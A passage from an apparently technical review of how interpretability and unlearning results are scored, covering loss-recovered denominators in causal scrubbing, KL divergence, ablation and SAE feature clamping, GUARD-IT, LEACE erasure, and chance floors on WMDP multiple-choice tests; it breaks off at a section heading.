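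Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that classifies whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, and a more specific one that combined them recovered 72%. On this scale, 100% was the model's normal loss of 0.0003, and 0% was its loss after the team randomly permuted the correct labels, which has the same effect as resampling the model's final answer. An explanation in which the model's answer is unrelated to its input would therefore score 0%.

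According to the appendix, this loss is higher than that of a well-calibrated guess made with no information. In the parentheses experiment, the loss with permuted labels was 4.30. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have had a loss of 0.57. The explanation that recovered 72% left a loss of 1.22, about twice that of the constant guess. If the constant guess were the 0% mark, that explanation would score −113%, and the 88% score would fall to about 10%.

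The team made this choice because it wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does, including the wrong ones. After the swaps the model is still very confident, so its few wrong answers add a lot to the loss, as in the two-input classifier described earlier. Its outputs can therefore carry a good deal of information about the right answer and still have a higher loss than a constant guess. Making the model less confident would probably remove much of the excess, so −113% is also a poor summary. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix itself describes the percentage as "not very meaningful as a fraction" and uses it as an aid for comparing losses.

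The score can also exceed 100%. Some parts of a model suppress a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply. On inputs where it does apply, those parts only worsen the model's performance, so an explanation that omits them can make the model perform better than it normally does.

The same project used a different zero point in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Induction heads help a model continue repeated sequences, so if "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Durs", they help it predict "ley". The normal loss was 0.160. The team set the 0% mark at 0.213, the loss when the induction heads were given activations from another text. The standard account of how these heads work recovered only 35% of the difference, while a refined version recovered 86%.

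The denominator here was only 0.053, the amount that these heads contribute. Under the standard account, the loss was about 0.034 above normal. If the team had set the 0% mark 3 points above the normal loss, the same account would have recovered 98.9%, and refining it would have seemed largely unnecessary. Causal scrubbing did not become popular, however. A member of the team later commented under the original post that one reason was that it makes researchers' explanations look bad.

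### Differences, divergence and compute

The simplest alternative is to report the rise in loss without dividing it. In the worked example, the rise is 0.3 for the good substitute and 1.0 for the poor one. Gao and colleagues find raw losses hard to interpret, but converting them to probabilities helps. A rise of 0.3 means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by 26%, and a rise of 1.0 means it fell by 63%.

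The average loss can miss changes that cancel out. If the substitute lowers the loss on one token from 2 to 1 and raises it on another from 2 to 3, the average doesn't change and the loss recovered is 100%. A comment under the post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* raises this problem for causal scrubbing, which usually compares average losses before and after the swaps. Looking at examples one by one would reveal both changes.

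Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole set of next-token probabilities before and after the substitution:

$$KL = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the clean model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability with the substitute in place. Suppose the clean model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the substitute changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first word is the one that comes next, the loss doesn't change at all, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Positive and negative changes can't cancel either, because KL is never below zero.

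If the next words occurred with the probabilities that the clean model gives them, the average rise in loss would equal the average KL divergence. The two differ when the clean model's probabilities are wrong, so a substitute that corrects some of the model's mistakes will look better on loss than on KL. KL is the better choice when the goal is to preserve the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. However, some of that behaviour may be noise, and the causal scrubbing team preferred average loss partly because matching every output would require an explanation to account for that noise too. Gao and colleagues and SAEBench compute both KL and loss.

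Gao and colleagues prefer to convert the loss into compute by finding how much pretraining a model would need to reach the same loss. This replaces the ablated model in the comparison with a weaker but working one, which is much closer to the models people use. The conversion requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, and few researchers outside the large laboratories have one for the model they study. It also describes only the average loss. A model trained with a tenth of the compute and a full model with an SAE in it may have the same loss but fail on different things.

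Using mean or optimal ablation in the denominator still gives a convenient percentage and is stricter than using zero ablation in the worked example, but a paper has to name the dataset used for the ablation. The safest practice is to publish the clean, substitute and ablated losses, so that readers can compute the score with any of these denominators or ignore the denominator.

### Narrow capabilities in a broad average

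None of these choices helps when the damage affects only a small part of the text. If a fraction $p$ of the tokens depends on a capability and the loss on those tokens rises by $\delta$ without it, the average loss rises by only $p\,\delta$.

Suppose one token in a thousand requires the model to read chess notation. An intervention lowers the probability of the right answer on those tokens from 74% to 0.5%, which raises their loss from 0.3 to 5.3. The average loss over all tokens rises by 0.005. With the ablation losses from the worked example, loss recovered is 99.94% for zero ablation and 99.75% for the optimal constant. Loss recovered barely falls even with the strictest of the three denominators, although the model can no longer read chess notation. Average KL and compute-equivalent loss have the same weakness, because they also average over all the text.

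Measuring the loss only on the chess tokens makes the damage visible, and the choice of ablation in the denominator again affects the score. If zeroing raises the loss on those tokens to 12.0 and the optimal constant raises it to 6.0, the scores are 57% and 12%. The induction-head experiment similarly measured the loss only on tokens after which repetition is especially helpful for predicting the next one.

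The sample used to measure loss recovered may not contain the capability at all. SAEBench uses 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, about 410,000 tokens in total, from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A skill that affects one token in a million would probably not occur in them. That is enough text for comparing SAEs, but it can't show that an intervention spared everything else, only that the model still predicts ordinary text about as well as before. If an intervention meant to remove one narrow capability also removed a second one by accident, the average loss would barely change.

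Testing many subjects separately is more informative. SAEBench's unlearning test, which edits an SAE's features, checks what the model has retained by measuring its accuracy on categories of MMLU questions. Subjects close to the target deserve the most attention, as CUT's losses on virology and computer security showed. A skill that no category covers can still disappear unnoticed, so researchers can claim that an intervention spared other capabilities only if they tested them.

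An edit made through an SAE needs one more baseline, because the SAE's reconstruction error harms the model even when nobody has changed a feature. If the clean loss is 3.0, the loss with the unedited SAE is 3.3 and the loss after the edit is 3.4, the edit itself added 0.1 and the SAE the other 0.3. In several of its tests SAEBench removes the SAE's part by adding the reconstruction error back:

$$x' = \hat{x}_{\text{edited}} + (x - \hat{x})$$

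With no edit, $x'$ equals $x$ and the model runs as it normally would, so any change in its performance comes from the edited features.

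## Removing a capability by ablation

Some methods for removing a capability leave an ablation in place permanently. The replacement value then becomes part of the model people use, and if it passes false information to later layers, it does so every time the ablation applies.

### Cutting connections in GPT-2

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried to make GPT-2 small write less toxic text by cutting a few connections between its components. Each component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so the researchers could replace one attention head's output in the sum that one later head reads while every other component still received the original. The model has 11,611 such connections, or edges, among 158 parts: the input, the output, the heads and the MLP blocks.

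Training chose which edges to cut. Each edge from part A to part B has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and B receives

$$w\, v_A + (1 - w)\, \mu_A$$

where $v_A$ is A's real output and $\mu_A$ is the replacement value, either zero or A's mean over the training text. All the weights start at 1, and training adjusts them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{toxic}} + \lambda R$$

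The two losses are measured on ordinary web text and on toxic posts from the forum 4chan, and $R$ penalises cuts. At the end, the researchers cut every edge whose weight is below a threshold and restore the rest. The search therefore picks edges based on the effect of replacing the output with one particular value, so a set of cuts found with zeros might not work with means.

The table compares these results with those of task arithmetic (the negated task vector described earlier) and fine-tuning on the same two losses. A classifier scored the model's completions of toxic prompts for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The "worst prompts" are those for which the original model's completion scored above 0.9.

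| Model | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 |
| 12 edges cut, zeros | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 |
| 84 edges cut, means | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 |

Cutting 12 edges, about 0.1% of the total, lowered toxicity by more than a quarter and barely affected ordinary text. But Li, Davies and Nadeau define removing a behaviour as giving the model a high loss on examples of it, and by that standard the cuts removed almost nothing. With mean ablation, the loss on toxic text even fell slightly. The edited model writes toxic text less often but predicts it as well as before, which suggests that the cuts changed its default behaviour without removing the capability. The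 paper reports that the 12-edge model beat task arithmetic on every measure, but its results show that task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text more.

The fall on the worst prompts is probably overstated too. If the model samples its completions at random, a second run of the unedited model would also score below 0.944 on those prompts, because the researchers chose them for their high scores in the first run.

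Ablating with zeros took 12 cuts and ablating with means took 84, but the comparison isn't clean because $\alpha$ was 0.2 for zeros and 0.15 for means. The lower value gives less reward for raising the toxic loss, so if anything it should have led to fewer cuts. A possible reason for the gap is that zero also removes the constant part of an output, so each cut changes more. Li, Davies and Nadeau say that zero can be so unusual for a component that it acts as a strong signal itself. They think the mean better represents missing information, but they cite an argument that it can also put the model in unusual states and that random samples may be preferable. Random samples would be awkward in a finished model, though, because its answers would vary with the draw.

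In a second experiment, they treated every weight of a small digit classifier as an edge, so cutting an edge meant deleting a weight. Cutting 400 of about 38,000 weights lowered accuracy on the digit 3 from nearly perfect to 21%, where guessing gives 20%. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%.

### Sparse-autoencoder features below zero

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, edited SAE features instead of whole components. If a feature has activation $f$ on a token and adds to the residual stream along direction $d$, the two edits they compared change the stream by

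$$\text{set to zero: } -f\,d \qquad \text{clamp to } -c\text{: } -(f + c)\,d$$

They clamped the feature only on tokens where it was active. To avoid counting lucky guesses, they tested only the 172 WMDP biology questions that Gemma 2B answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options.

Farrell and colleagues tested a feature that was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. Before any intervention, the model gave the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, A, a probability above 99%. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and clamping it to −5 had very little. The probability of A began to fall between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave more than 99% to the wrong answer, C. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions hadn't dropped even at −30. They conclude that setting features to zero is ineffective and that negative values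 are necessary.

Unlike a component, an SAE feature has a natural "off" state of zero. It is off on most tokens, so the later layers are used to processing text without it. Setting it to zero therefore removes its contribution with little spoofing. If this has no effect, the model didn't need the feature to answer the question, but other features, or the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, may have carried the same information.

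Clamping a feature to a negative value does more than turn it off. If the feature's activation is 4, clamping it to −20 moves the stream by 24 units. The first 4 remove the feature, and the other 20 add a signal that the SAE could never produce, because ReLU rules out negative activations. As with the two-input classifier, the confident wrong answer looks more like spoofing than missing knowledge. The clamped model was right on 5 of the question's 24 orderings, and guessing would be right on 6, so counting correct answers would have hidden how confident the model was in the original ordering.

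Farrell and colleagues separated the detection of biology text from the signal inserted afterwards by keeping the original features as triggers but clamping randomly chosen features instead. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, this greatly weakened the unlearning and did more damage to ordinary text, so the chosen directions mattered. In Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as the real ones. It seems that the SAE in that model detected biology text and triggered a large disturbance, and that almost any disturbance would have had the same effect.

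With ten or more features clamped in Gemma 2 2B, the method lowered the WMDP score about as far as RMU did. It harmed performance on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU but added less loss on web text. The low loss is unsurprising because the researchers had discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of ordinary tokens, so the clamp rarely applied there. They concluded that the approach would need large improvements to succeed. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends the approach. Work on the idea was still appearing in September 2026, with *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

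### Two replacement values in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues turned this method into SAEBench's unlearning test. The test finds features that are active more often on biology papers than on WikiText and clamps them to negative values whenever they are active. An SAE scores well if the model's accuracy falls on WMDP's biology questions but not on other subjects in MMLU.

Two other SAEBench tests set features to zero because this removes a concept's influence only if the researcher has found all the features that carry it. Pushing a few features hard can change the model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, which limits what the unlearning score can show. One of the two tests starts with a classifier that was meant to detect people's professions but also learned to rely on gender. The test zeroes a small number of gender features, 20 in the main results, and measures how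 much accuracy on professions improves. The other zeroes the features for one class and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work.

An unlearning score can therefore be high even if the SAE has captured only part of the biology knowledge. If unlearning worked by setting the chosen features to zero, that would be much stronger evidence that those features held the knowledge, at least at that layer.

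### Feature scores and the effects of zeroing

Choosing features by how often they are active has a further weakness. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, scores computed only from activations and outputs on natural prompts cannot determine what an intervention will do. If features A and B always have the same activation in the data, the data would look the same whether the output depended only on A or only on B. Zeroing A would change the output in the first case and do nothing in the second.

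The gradient estimate used in circuit searches usually predicts the direction of the effect of zeroing a feature. In tests of four model-SAE pairs on eleven tasks, it was right in 91–97% of cases where zeroing a single feature had any effect. A linear probe fitted to activations was right in only 17–35%. The probe probably did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that were inactive there.

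In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature with the highest score hardly changed this, but zeroing the feature ranked 23rd, an edit only a quarter as large, raised it to 40.3%. Guo, Li and Chen picked the example after seeing the results, and they weren't studying unlearning. Still, their argument applies to SAEBench's way of choosing features, which also relies on activations alone. Farrell and colleagues had found that choosing features by gradient in Gemma 2B caused slightly fewer side effects.

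However, a gradient describes only small changes. On the bat question, the score for the correct answer hardly moved until the clamp was well below zero, so a gradient taken at the feature's normal value would be a poor guide to the effect of clamping it to −20.

### Redirecting activations behind a gate

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, present GUARD-IT, which needs no SAE and changes no weights. Before deployment, it groups the forget documents by topic and records the model's average internal state at one layer for each group and for the retain set ($\bar h^r$). A separate small model then compares each user query with the topics. If no topic is similar enough, the original model answers as usual.

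If the gate does open, GUARD-IT averages the recorded states of the matching topics into a vector $p$ and removes the part that points in the same direction as the retain average:

$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot \bar h^r}{\lVert \bar h^r \rVert^2}\, \bar h^r$$

It then scales $v$ to the length of a typical activation, subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the result from the current state, and rescales the state to its original length. The retain average therefore determines which part of the forget direction to leave alone, and is not used as a replacement value.

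In an invented example, $\bar h^r$ is (10, 0), and both $p$ and the current state are (10, 2). Then $v$ is (0, 2), which GUARD-IT stretches to about (0, 10.1). With $\alpha = 0.2$, the second entry of the state falls from 2 to about 0, which removes the forget component. With $\alpha = 1$, the state becomes (7.9, −6.4), so the forget component is more than three times its original size and has the opposite sign. Like a negative clamp, a large $\alpha$ reverses the forget component instead of removing it, and the value at which this begins depends on the input. In tests on facts about fictional authors, Turani and colleagues used values from 0.2 for the smaller Llama models to 1.0 for Qwen.

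GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. It therefore removed 92% of the cybersecurity capability, measured as accuracy above chance. RMU's published scores are 28.20% on the cybersecurity questions and 57.50% on MMLU, so it removed 82% by the same measure.

GUARD-IT doesn't change the model's weights. Anyone who can switch off the gate or delete the stored vectors can restore the original model, with its 43.10% accuracy, without fine-tuning. A model can therefore score near chance while all the information remains in its weights. Turani and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method only for companies that keep their weights private. Farrell and colleagues accept the same limit for clamping, which also changes only activations. The low score may be what matters for a company whose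 users can only send queries, but it gives no reason to think that the weights would be safe to release.

The gate also changes what the MMLU score measures. In the fictional-author tests, the researchers removed the gate and the topic groups and applied a single vector to every input. The smallest Llama model's utility score, which covers retained and general knowledge, fell from 0.60 to 0.00. The edit can be very destructive, and the method preserves other abilities mainly by not applying it to most queries. But this means the original model answers any forget question that the gate misses. The gate opened for 86% of plain forget questions and 74% of those wrapped in jailbreak prompts.

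Turani and colleagues give good evidence that GUARD-IT does more than make the model refuse. When they kept the gate but replaced the edit with an instruction to refuse, the smallest model's forgetting score was 0.13, compared with 0.68 with the edit. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answers, which a refusal hardly changes.

The edit also overshoots. Membership-inference attacks use a model's loss to guess whether it was trained on a given text, and random guessing scores 0.5. If the information were simply absent, the attacks should score close to that. With GUARD-IT switched on, four of the five attacks scored about 0.25, because the model's loss was higher on the forgotten material than on similar material it had never seen. An attacker who reversed the guesses would score about 0.75.

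### Erasure to a shared mean

Linear concept erasure comes closer to making information absent without inserting a new signal. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for erasing a labelled concept, such as a writer's gender or a word's part of speech, from a model's activations:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, $W$ rescales the activations so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ keeps only the directions correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. If the entries are already uncorrelated with equal variance and the concept has two values, this simplifies to

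$$r(x) = x - u\,u^{\top}(x - \mu)$$

where $u$ has length 1 and points from one group's mean to the other's. The formula replaces the component along $u$ with its average and leaves everything else alone, so it is mean ablation of a single direction.

Suppose two equally common groups average 10 and 14 along $u$. LEACE sets this component to 12 for every input. Setting it to zero would hide the group just as well, but would give later layers a value far from those they normally receive. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common form of steering, which subtracts a concept's direction from the activations, is a special case of LEACE when the activations have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations. In that case, the mean is already zero, so the two choices are the same.

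An experiment in *LEACE* shows how much the difference can matter. It compares the paper's method with SAL, an earlier method that doesn't add the mean back or adjust for correlations. The researchers erased part-of-speech information at every layer, fitting each layer's eraser after editing the layers before it. As a control, they erased as many random directions as the concept occupied. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text.

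| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

In LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04, so an experiment with SAL alone would have greatly overstated how much the model relies on part of speech. Even LEACE probably does more than remove the concept. After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a model that uses only token frequencies, and losing part of speech alone shouldn't make a model that bad. LEACE makes the smallest possible average change to the activations, but that may not be the least harmful change. The random control is also weak because it matches the number of directions but not the size of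 the change.

LEACE guarantees that, under a convex loss such as cross-entropy, no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than the best predictor that ignores the activation. Erasure gives both groups the same mean activation, and a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. Since the means are equal, a predictor that always gives its output at that mean does at least as well without using the activation.

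The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, and the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear. For example, suppose an activation is always 0 in one group and equally often −1 and 1 in the other. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but the absolute value still identifies the group every time. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear predictor without ruining the activations is infeasible in general.

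*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can keep some information, because it can still rank one group above the other when their means are equal. Suppose group A always scores 0, and group B scores 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, but a random member of B outranks a member of A 75% of the time. If the groups are the same size, labeling every score above 0.5 as B and the rest as A is correct 87.5% of the time.

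LEACE also needs labels for what it erases, and hazardous knowledge isn't a single labelled property. A researcher could label text as biology or not and erase that distinction, which would stop linear predictors trained with a convex loss from detecting whether text is about biology. The model's weights would be unchanged, so they would still store the facts it uses to answer biology questions.

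## Floors in multiple-choice and other tests

Researchers usually treat 25% on WMDP, the score expected from guessing, as complete forgetting. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a score close to 25% as the hoped-for result, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats scores closer to 25% as a sign of stronger unlearning. This baseline is convenient because it doesn't require a second model for comparison.

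But a model can score well above 25% without the hazardous knowledge, or score 25% or less while still having it. GUARD-IT came close to 25% without changing any weights. Accuracy also stops reflecting further changes to the model once it reaches chance, so a much harsher edit may get the same score as a mild one.

### Answering without the knowledge

Ruling out one wrong option on every question raises the expected score from 25% to 33%, and ruling out two raises it to 50%. The form of the options can also help. If the correct option were the longest on 40% of the questions, always picking the longest would score 40%. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) quotes a WMDP question about the first step in setting up a "OneDrive listener" in a hacking tool. Only the correct option contains both words, so a model could pick it without any knowledge of the tool.

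Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, found that Gemma 2 9B correctly answered more than 63% of the questions in TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, without any training on those authors. Guessing among the six options would score 17%. One question was about how an author uses her Chilean background in her novels, and the wrong options described novels about Japanese gardens, Russian folklore and other unrelated subjects.

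If the baseline were guessing, a model that fell back to 63% after unlearning would seem to remember the invented authors even if it had forgotten them completely. Easley and Farquhar dropped every question that a model could answer without knowing the authors. They could identify those questions because the authors are invented. This is harder to do for biology and cybersecurity, because a model has usually seen real material on those subjects before anyone tests it.

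### A higher floor for the cybersecurity questions

Easley and Farquhar's own method, LIRA, changes how a model represents requests internally. For unlearning, it trains the middle layers until a classifier applied to their output can no longer distinguish hazardous requests from ordinary ones. It lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58% to 37%, which looks like a partial success if the target is 25%.

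They argue that the target should be higher. In a sample of 128 questions, they judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge would guess on the other 108 and still answer those 20 as before. If $a$ is its accuracy on the harmless questions, then

$$\text{floor} = \frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times a}{128}$$

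Setting $a$ to the model's overall accuracy of 58% gives a floor of 30%. Easley and Farquhar consider this estimate conservative because the harmless questions tend to be basic. If the model answers all of them correctly, the floor is 37%. RMU's shares in the table are based on a 24-point fall in the same model's accuracy.

| Floor | Share removed, LIRA (58% to 37%) | Share removed, RMU (58% to 34%) |
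|---|---|---|
| 25%, guessing on every question | 64% | 73% |
| 30%, harmless accuracy of 58% | 75% | 86% |
| 37%, harmless accuracy of 100% | 100% | 114% |

LIRA left either a third of the capability or none of it, depending on what one assumes about 20 questions. With the highest floor, RMU removed too much and probably damaged some of the harmless knowledge.

The match between LIRA's 37% and the 37% floor is weaker evidence than it looks. Easley and Farquhar stopped training once accuracy fell below 38%, so the final score partly reflects their stopping rule. The floor is also uncertain, because finding 20 harmless questions among 128 is compatible with a true share of 10% to 23%, which would put the highest floor between 33% and 42%. The overall score also doesn't show which questions the model still answers correctly. A model that guessed on the harmless questions and scored 39% on the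 dangerous ones would also get 37%. Reporting separate scores for the two groups would show whether this happened.

### Questions that the forget corpus doesn't answer

Expecting accuracy to fall to chance after unlearning also assumes that the model learned the answers from the documents in the forget set. Hu and colleagues had reason to doubt this, because their method, SHRED, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by only about 3 to 5 points. SHRED lowers the probability of the most informative words in each forget-set document, so it can only remove what those documents contain.

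To find out why, Hu and colleagues searched the matching forget corpus for the words of seven or more characters in each correct answer. At least one of these words appeared in the corpus for 92.9% of the 1,273 biology questions, but only 46.1% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

Many of the matches were coincidences. Hu and colleagues inspected five from cybersecurity and found four spurious. In one, the correct answer mentioned a "special character" in a password, and the matching document used "specially" in a passage about graphics memory. Only one of the five documents contained relevant information, a command similar to the one in the OneDrive question. Hu and colleagues estimate that a model could learn the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions from the corpus.

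That estimate is rough, because one genuine match in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 72%. A fifth of 46.1% is 9%, which is slightly below the range Hu and colleagues give. They treat 46.1% as an upper bound, but their search would miss an answer made of short words or one that the corpus explains in different terms. They inspected only cybersecurity matches, so the 92.9% for biology may also include coincidences.

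Even so, the estimate puts the floor well above 25%. WMDP reports that Zephyr-7B scored 42.9% before unlearning. If the corpus taught 10–15% of the questions and the model did as well on those as on the rest, forgetting them completely would lower accuracy by 2 or 3 points. If the model had answered all of those questions correctly, the drop would be 8 to 11 points. Accuracy would then be between 32% and 41%, and SHRED's small drop would be about what we should expect.

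RMU lowers the score much further. Hu and colleagues attribute this to RMU disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole domain, including questions whose answers the corpus never taught. The larger drop counts against RMU if the claim is that it removed the influence of particular documents, because removing that influence alone would lower the score less. If a company wants to remove the hazardous capability, a target near chance, adjusted for harmless questions, still makes sense. Hu and colleagues also accept WMDP as a test of whether a model retains a hazardous capability.

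### Scores below chance

A model that doesn't know the answers should not score far below 25% on four-option questions, because it doesn't know which option to avoid. Yet *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores as the strongest forgetting in its comparison. Its method for unlearning parts of MMLU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 60.2% to 14.2% on economics, from 56.7% to 15.3% on law, and from 38.8% to 14.6% on physics. RMU lowered accuracy to 27–28% on all three. On economics, the share of above-chance accuracy removed is 131% for the paper's method and 93% for RMU. Even on a test of only 100 questions, random guessing would score 14% or lower less than 1% of the time.

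One possible cause is systematic avoidance. Suppose a model recognises the correct answer on a fraction $k$ of the questions and always picks something else, but guesses on the rest. Its score is

$$0.25 \times (1 - k)$$

A score of 14.2% gives a $k$ of 43%. If the original model answered each question either from knowledge or by guessing, its score of 60.2% implies that it answered 47% of them from knowledge. The economics result is therefore what we would expect if nearly all of that knowledge had survived and now led the model away from the right answer. If the model also gave the avoided answer the lowest probability, a person could recover much of the knowledge by always choosing the model's least likely option, which would score 57%.

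Avoidance can't be the whole explanation, though. By the same calculation, the original model knew only 18% of the physics answers, but a score of 14.6% would require avoiding the right answer on 42% of the questions. Refusals and gibberish may have contributed, if the scoring counted them as wrong. A model that guessed on 57% of the questions and gave no usable letter on the rest would also score 14.2%.

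Under either explanation, a score of 14.2% is no better evidence of forgetting than RMU's 27.3%. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by counting the unusable answers and by rescoring the test with the option the model rates least likely as its answer. A model that lacks the knowledge should also get about 25% on the rescored test.

### Always choosing the same letter

A model that always answers A, rather than guessing at random, scores 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Easley and Farquhar point out that, judged by accuracy alone, teaching a model to do this would count as unlearning. If the correct answers are spread unevenly, the score depends on which letter the model picks. A model that always chose C would score 29% on a test where C was correct 29% of the time.

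Gu and colleagues found this kind of bias in models unlearned with methods based on gradient ascent. When they added a fifth option, E, "I don't know", to WMDP's biology questions, these models chose it far more often than others did. The unlearned models chose E about as often when it read "I like the weather in California", so their choice of "I don't know" is not good evidence that they recognised their own ignorance.

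The researchers then placed the extra option at random among the five positions. A model unlearned with negative preference optimisation chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the sentence about the weather 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. The model had been choosing the extra option for its position, regardless of its meaning. Its first-token probabilities were also sharply concentrated on a few tokens, whereas an unsure model would spread them over the options.

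Shuffling the options, or trying every ordering as Farrell and colleagues did, stops the position of the correct answers from helping or hurting a model that always picks the same letter. But that model still scores 25%, the same as guessing, and its preference for one letter may hide knowledge it has kept. Researchers therefore also need to report how often the model chose each letter.

The scoring method can also introduce errors. Some evaluations take the single most likely token as the answer, even though a model may split its probability for one option between "A" and "a". Easley and Farquhar first add up the probabilities of the different forms of each letter, and they saw many cases where this changed the model's answer.

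### How close to 25% is close enough

The score of a model that guesses independently on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

The standard deviation of a random guesser's score is 1.2 percentage points on the 1,273 biology questions and 1.0 on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. A guesser would score between 22.6% and 27.4% on biology 95% of the time, and between 23.1% and 26.9% on cybersecurity. A model that always picks the same letter has no such spread, because its score is the share of questions with that letter as the correct answer. That share can fall outside these ranges, so a score outside them doesn't prove that a model knows anything.

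A score inside the range doesn't prove that a model has none of the tested knowledge either. A model that could answer 40 of the biology questions correctly and guessed the rest would average 27.4%. On cybersecurity, a model that could answer about 50 and guessed the rest would average 26.9%. Those questions are a small fraction of each test, but a few specific facts might matter a great deal to someone planning an attack.

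The error grows when scores are converted into the share of the capability removed. For Zephyr-7B, an error of 2.4 points on biology changes that share by about 6 percentage points. An error of 1.9 points on cybersecurity changes it by about 11, because the model scored lower on cybersecurity before unlearning.

Differences between methods near the floor are therefore often too small to interpret. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* compares seven methods on Zephyr-7B, and the resulting models score 26–29% on biology and 27–31% on cybersecurity. Two models guessing independently could easily differ by 3 points on the biology questions. The same seven models range from 43% to 55% on MMLU, so most of the visible difference between the methods is in how much they damaged general ability.

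### Answer probabilities

Answer probabilities can keep changing when accuracy is at its floor, which is why Huang used them to assess GPT-2's addition. A model that gives each of four letters 25% probability has a loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. A model that always gives A 99% and divides the rest equally also gets 25% accuracy if the correct letters are balanced, but its average loss is 4.28. A loss far above 1.39 means that the model is confident in wrong answers rather than just unsure of the right ones.

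Unlike multiple-choice accuracy, loss on a written answer has no natural value that indicates ignorance, and the two measures can lead to very different conclusions. Easley and Farquhar measured both loss and accuracy on Gemma 2 9B for LIRA, RMU and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Change in multiple-choice accuracy | Rise in loss on cybersecurity answers to forget | Rise in loss on harmless computing answers |
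|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −21.2 points | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| RMU | −24.0 points | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | −1.1 points | 35.5 | 1.9 |

Gradient difference raised the loss far more than the other methods did, but it barely lowered multiple-choice accuracy. The accuracy result is more convincing here, because a model that can still pick the right answers hasn't lost the knowledge. Easley and Farquhar consider a fall in accuracy necessary but not sufficient for unlearning, and they regard unlearning as superficial if the loss stays the same.

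A high loss can mean that the model has stopped using one particular wording. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* explains that because a model's probabilities add up to one, pushing down the target answer pushes up others, mostly ones that were already likely, and these tend to be paraphrases. In one TOFU example, negative preference optimisation lowered the probability score from 0.98 to 0.06 for a sentence about the language an author writes in. The model then correctly answered, "She mainly writes in English."

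A model that had never heard of this author might also have guessed English, so the example is weak evidence by itself. But the paper also compared many answers with those of a model retrained without the forget set. The unlearned model's answers were considerably closer in meaning to the originals than the retrained model's were, which is hard to explain by guessing. A low probability for the reference answer can therefore be mistaken for evidence of removal, and a high one for evidence of memory when the answer is easy to guess.

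### Written answers and internal states

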